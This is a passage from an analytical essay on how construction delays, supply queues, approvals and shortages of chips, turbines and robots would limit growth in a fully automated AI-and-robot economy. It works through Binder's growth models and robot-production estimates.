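The third factor would take time. A former accountant can carry materials within days but would need years to learn to wire a substation. According to the contractors' survey, 83% of firms already lose some new field workers within 90 days of hiring them. More workers also need more cranes, materials and machines. Even a crew ten times as large can't get more wafers out of the same EUV machine.

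Output could rise tenfold without any single project getting faster, if an economy built a hundred fabs at a time instead of ten. The first two factors affect a single project most directly, and together they would make the physical work six times faster. If the structure and installation in the 38-month example went six times faster, with approvals still cut to one month, the fab would take about 24 months. It would take 27 months if that work went only twice as fast, so tripling the speed again saves only another three months.

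Halving construction time is fairly plausible even if people still do the building, since Taiwanese builders already put up fabs in about half the time it takes in the United States. They rely on long experience and night shifts. AI planning could supply some of that experience but not the night shifts, though robots could work at night anywhere.

Binder's own assumptions are closer to build times. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews him about a model of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The model assumes that approvals take no time, that robots working around the clock with many prefabricated parts put up structures in three to six months, and that commissioning and most factory production go about three times as fast as now. Under these assumptions, with installation and qualification both three times as fast, the fab in the example would take 8 to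 11 months. Materials and testing seem to only just allow this.

But Binder deliberately leaves out queues. He counts the three months a factory spends making a transformer and ignores the years its buyer waits for a place in the schedule. This makes sense for an economy whose equipment factories have already expanded to meet demand, but the first projects that use robots will have to join the same queues as everyone else. If the tools arrive in month 18, Binder's assumptions give about 23 months instead of 8 to 11.

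The assumption about structures is well supported for simple buildings. Tesla finished the main building of its second phase in Shanghai in under five months with human workers. A fab is much harder, since a large one needs 30 to 40 million hours of construction work. A robot working 20 hours a day would put in about 3,650 hours in six months. If each robot were as productive per hour as a person, 8,000 to 11,000 of them could build the fab in that time. An ordinary two-year build needs about as many people, so the site would be no more crowded. Finishing in three months would take twice as many robots, and they would get in each other's way.

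The assumption that production could be three times faster is less secure. It would mean processing wafers in about 30 days instead of 90. Even Rapidus is aiming for only 50 days on ordinary wafers, and it has not yet shown that it can do this in volume.

Few people have published estimates that can be compared with Binder's. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers should choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about AI, and estimate how long the technology would take to develop. The only public example it could cite was Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build. The person who posted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show such rapid growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

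The robots would also have to be built first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been produced by spring 2025. A single fab on Binder's schedule would have needed about a tenth of them if all its builders were humanoid robots, though other kinds of machine could do part of the work.

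## How far would construction delays slow a fully automated economy?

In an economy where AI and robots do all the work, construction delays might lengthen the doubling time of output from about 0.9 years to between 1 and 1.4 years. They would slow the first doubling more, perhaps adding two or three years to it.

Output could grow this fast because machines would build more machines. At present a new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, their output could go into building more factories, which would in turn build more. Each delay postpones this reinvestment, so the economy loses the output of both the late factory and everything that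 factory would have helped to build.

### The fastest possible growth

Binder's calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady growth that a set of industries can sustain if it reinvests everything.

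Suppose a tiny economy has 100 machines. Some make two tonnes of steel a year each. The others make two new machines a year each, using one tonne of steel per machine. If 50 machines make steel, they produce 100 tonnes a year, which is enough for the other 50 to build 100 new machines. The stock of machines then grows at 100% a year. Any other split gives slower growth. If only 20 machines make steel, for example, there is enough for 40 new machines a year, and 60 of the 80 machine-builders are idle.

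The real tables cover about 400 industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Binder takes the American tables for 2017 and replaces all labour with computing power and $30,000 robots. If plants run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance, output grows at 0.79 a year. This is a continuous rate, so

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.69 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.88 years

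At today's working hours, output would grow at a rate of 0.56 per year and double every 1.2 years. These figures require no new technology beyond the AI and the robots. They measure physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to be very meaningful. Machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%.

### What a delay does to growth

A model with a single kind of capital shows how delays affect this rate. Suppose capital produces new capital at a rate k, and each new piece becomes usable only after a delay of L years. The capital that enters service today then comes from the smaller economy of L years ago:

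growth of capital today = k × (capital L years ago)

If the economy grows steadily at a rate r, its capital L years ago was exp(−rL) times what it is now. Dividing both sides by today's capital gives

r = k × exp(−rL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. The table gives the equation's solutions for k = 0.8 a year, close to Binder's rate without delays, and for twice that.

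| Delay (years) | Growth at k = 0.8 | Doubling time at k = 0.8 (years) | Doubling time at k = 1.6 (years) | Gain in growth from doubling k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.88 | 2.16 | 1.3 times |

When construction delays are long, doubling the productivity of factories (k) raises growth by much less than a factor of two. At k = 0.8, halving a delay longer than about 3.5 years raises growth more than doubling k does.

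Construction delays alone can't bring growth down to anything near today's rate. They would hold growth to 3% a year only if every piece of capital were delayed by about 110 years. So economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth must have some reason other than construction times. Binder thinks they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

The equation describes steady growth, but the economy may take a while to reach it. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) proves that a one-sector economy with a construction delay has only one steady growth path, and that growth rises and falls as the economy approaches it. A burst of building produces a burst of new factories L years later, and those factories set off another burst of building.

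Delays matter most when everything else is fast. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a hypothetical energy system made of thin solar panels that need to last only a year, with storage and 1,000 km of power lines. The system could generate the energy needed to copy itself in about 10 days. If the factories that make it are counted too, the energy supply could double every 13 days without delays, or every 16 days once the time needed to process materials and build the factories is included. At that speed, a few days of transport between steps would matter more than the processing itself. Nobody has built anything like this, and the design allows for decades of engineering progress.

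### Binder's results with delays

Binder's main model gives buildings and other structures one delay and equipment another. The table shows the results when only structures have a delay.

| Delay for structures | Construction time it represents | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 0.68 | 1.02 |
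| 1 year | 2 years | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| 2 years | 4 years | 0.49 | 1.41 |

The one-sector equation gives almost the same answers as Binder's full model. Structures make up about half of all capital, so a two-year delay for structures should act like a one-year delay for all capital. With k = 0.79 and L = 1, both give 0.49, and the other rows agree to within about 0.01.

The second column is twice the first because materials and the money spent on them are tied up for about half the construction time on average. This rule slightly understates the delay for long projects in a fast-growing economy, because the earliest spending forgoes the most growth. At a growth rate of 0.49, a four-year build is equivalent to a delay of about 2.3 years rather than 2. The rule also fails when a finished building stands empty. If a completed fab building waits a year for its tools, the delay for the whole building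 grows by a year rather than six months.

In later work, Binder gave each sector its own delay and added start-up time for plants such as fabs and steelworks. This extra detail changed the growth rate little. With approvals removed and construction as fast as the best current examples, growth was 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 in the simpler model with similar delays.

Consumption slows growth more than delays do. In Binder's summary, more expensive mining and the switch away from fossil fuels reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 per year. Delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment reduce it further, to 0.59. If people also consume as much as a standard economic model of saving suggests, the growth rate falls to 0.32, and output doubles every 2.2 years.

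### The first doubling

All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy is more like the one with 20 steel machines, because it has plenty of shops, offices and hospitals but few factories that make machinery. Binder therefore also modelled the transition, using a simpler table of 71 sectors and keeping consumption at or above today's level.

In this model, the machinery and metals industries double within months because they start so small. Electricity grows much more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital for each unit of output. Binder expects it to double in about four years and again in another two. Since everything needs energy, electricity growth is probably the best single measure of how fast the whole economy can expand.

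The four-year doubling time for electricity depends heavily on construction delays. If the economy reinvests everything above today's consumption, electricity doubles in 2.4 years with no delay, 4.1 years with an average delay of six months, and 5.6 years with a delay of one year. A one-year delay adds more than three years to this first doubling, but only about half a year to each doubling in steady growth in the one-sector equation. This is probably because the economy has to wait several times in a row, first to build factories for machinery, then to equip other factories with that machinery, and only then to build most of the power plants.

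The model understates early growth by starting with nothing under construction, since a real economy would already be building fabs, power plants and turbine factories. But it also assumes that automation works well everywhere from the start, which overstates early growth because investors would need time to react and the first robot crews would still be learning.

### Do backlogs count?

Binder's delays exclude time spent in manufacturers' queues, which is reasonable for steady growth. A waiting order uses no steel or workshop space, so it ties up almost nothing the economy could use elsewhere. If turbine factories grow as fast as demand for turbines, a long queue need not form. Even if one did, buyers could order further ahead, though in an economy that doubles every year, ordering five years ahead means planning for an economy 32 times as large.

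The assumption fails in the first years, when demand jumps before the factories can expand. Suppose transformer makers can produce 100 units a year and have no queue. Orders then rise to 300 a year, and the makers need two years to triple their output. By then they have 400 unfilled orders, so a new customer waits about 1.3 years (400 ÷ 300). The wait stays that long until output exceeds the new level of orders. If the expansion takes four years instead, the wait reaches about 2.7 years.

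Doubling US electricity generation with gas would take at least 500 GW of new turbines, because American power plants generate about 500 GW on average. The world's factories can make 60 to 70 GW of gas turbines a year. If they took two years to expand, they would make about 130 GW in that time. To reach 500 GW by the end of the fourth year, they would then have to make 185 GW a year, nearly three times their present output, and send every turbine to the US. Filling their existing orders as well would raise that to about four and a half times. After that, crews would still have to build plants around the last turbines.

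Running existing plants for more hours would supply part of the extra power. Solar farms don't need turbines, but they need transformers, which also have long delivery times.

Binder's transition model limits each sector to the capacity it has, so it includes sector-wide shortages. But its 71 sectors are too broad to show a shortage of a single product. Gas turbines and chipmaking tools both count as machinery, along with tractors and air conditioners, so the model treats a spare tractor factory as if it could make turbines.

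Better planning could shorten the expansion by letting a turbine maker, its forging supplier and the company that builds the forging presses all expand at once, instead of each waiting for firm orders from the next. Building the presses and qualifying the parts would still take time, so five or six years seems a better guess than four for the first doubling of electricity, unless manufacturers have expanded a great deal before full automation arrives.

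### Would leading-edge chips be the bottleneck?

One reader of Binder's series suggested that the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year would be doubling leading-edge chip production. The reader still expected fairly fast growth overall, but doubted that spending alone could quickly expand an industry with such complexity and long lead times. A chip shortage might appear only after several doublings.

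Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that the calculation concerns an economy already set up for fast growth. He said chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that building more chip factories can make up for long lead times. He also doubted that chips would be a bottleneck during the transition, but he had not investigated this in detail and conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his model.

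The one-sector reasoning supports him if growth is steady. If a fab takes four years to build, its materials sit unused for about two years on average. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, that makes the fab exp(0.6 × 2) = 3.3 times as expensive as one built instantly. The economy can absorb this extra cost if chips are a small enough share of its total costs.

Large cost increases would slow a fully automated economy considerably, according to the tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing power, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. This contradicts Binder's essay, which says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly.

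In the first few years, a scarce input can limit growth even if it accounts for a small share of costs. A plant that lacks chips can't use a cheaper substitute, and ASML can't deliver EUV machines until its suppliers have made the parts. ASML sold at least 200 of these machines from 2021 to 2025. Doubling just that stock within a year would take about four times ASML's present output.

Whether this would hold back robots depends on how much computing power each one needs. Binder's central estimate is that matching a human brain takes one petaflop (a million billion calculations) per second. A current server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 times that, so ten million robots working around the clock would need about 2.7 million chips, or 27 times as many as the first Colossus data centre had in 2024. That seems manageable, but the estimate's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If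 each robot needed 100 times as much computing power, ten million would need 270 million chips. Binder accepts that growth could slow a lot if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, though he expects costs to fall quickly.

Many other chips in a robot, such as those that control its motors, can use older technology that doesn't need EUV machines, so manufacturers could probably expand production of them more easily. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is also more cautious than Binder's reply. It finds that energy is the tightest limit with current technology, but says chips, robots and other complex machinery could prove more limiting because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

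### How quickly could factories make the robots?

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then ask how many it could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and money was no object. By the end of 2030:

- 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million a year is plausible.
- More than 15 million a year would need unusual luck.

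Building factories would take most of the first year, leaving only about two of the three years for full-speed production. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Present output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold.

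In the middle of the plausible range, factories would have made roughly 5 million humanoids by the end of 2030. If each worked around the clock and did as much per hour as a person, they could replace about 20 million workers, nearly as many as American manufacturing and construction employ. One more year of doubling would bring the total to about 16 million. Binder's transition model reaches 20 million in about its fourth year, so the two estimates roughly agree despite using very different methods.

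Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion. They leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up the expansion after the first few waves. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought tentatively estimate that, with plenty of AI labour and today's physical technology, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

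### What the model leaves out

In steady growth, approvals would slow the economy less than their length suggests, because a permit application, like an order in a queue, uses almost no steel or machinery. But if output doubles every year and approvals take three years, developers have to apply today for sites to support an economy eight times as large. Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion but not stop it, since the work would move to places that allowed it, and those places would become rich. Developers can relocate a robot factory much more easily than a power line between two fixed points.

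There is enough land in principle. By the figures in the fourth part of the series, covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 330 times the power people use today, so five doublings of power use would require about a tenth of that land. But most suitable land already has owners or neighbours, who may object long before it runs out.

The 2.2-year doubling time depends on how much people save. Binder also calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. He expects competition to keep reinvestment high, because a country that reinvested all its output could, within two years, produce twice as much as an initially equal rival that reinvested only half. But people who expect the gains to go to someone else may vote for more consumption now.

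Binder argues that tasks that resist automation matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes the freed workers can learn the task. The argument is much weaker for a task like aligning the mirrors in an EUV machine, which few people can do and an office worker can't learn in a month.

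If an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. Rivals would have a strong reason to catch up, and perhaps to sabotage or attack the leader before they fell too far behind. Even a conflict without fighting could interrupt trade. Binder's steady-growth model assumes the US makes everything it needs, but American fabs get their EUV machines from the Netherlands. If those shipments stopped, the US would have to build its own EUV machine industry or expand using chips made with older methods.
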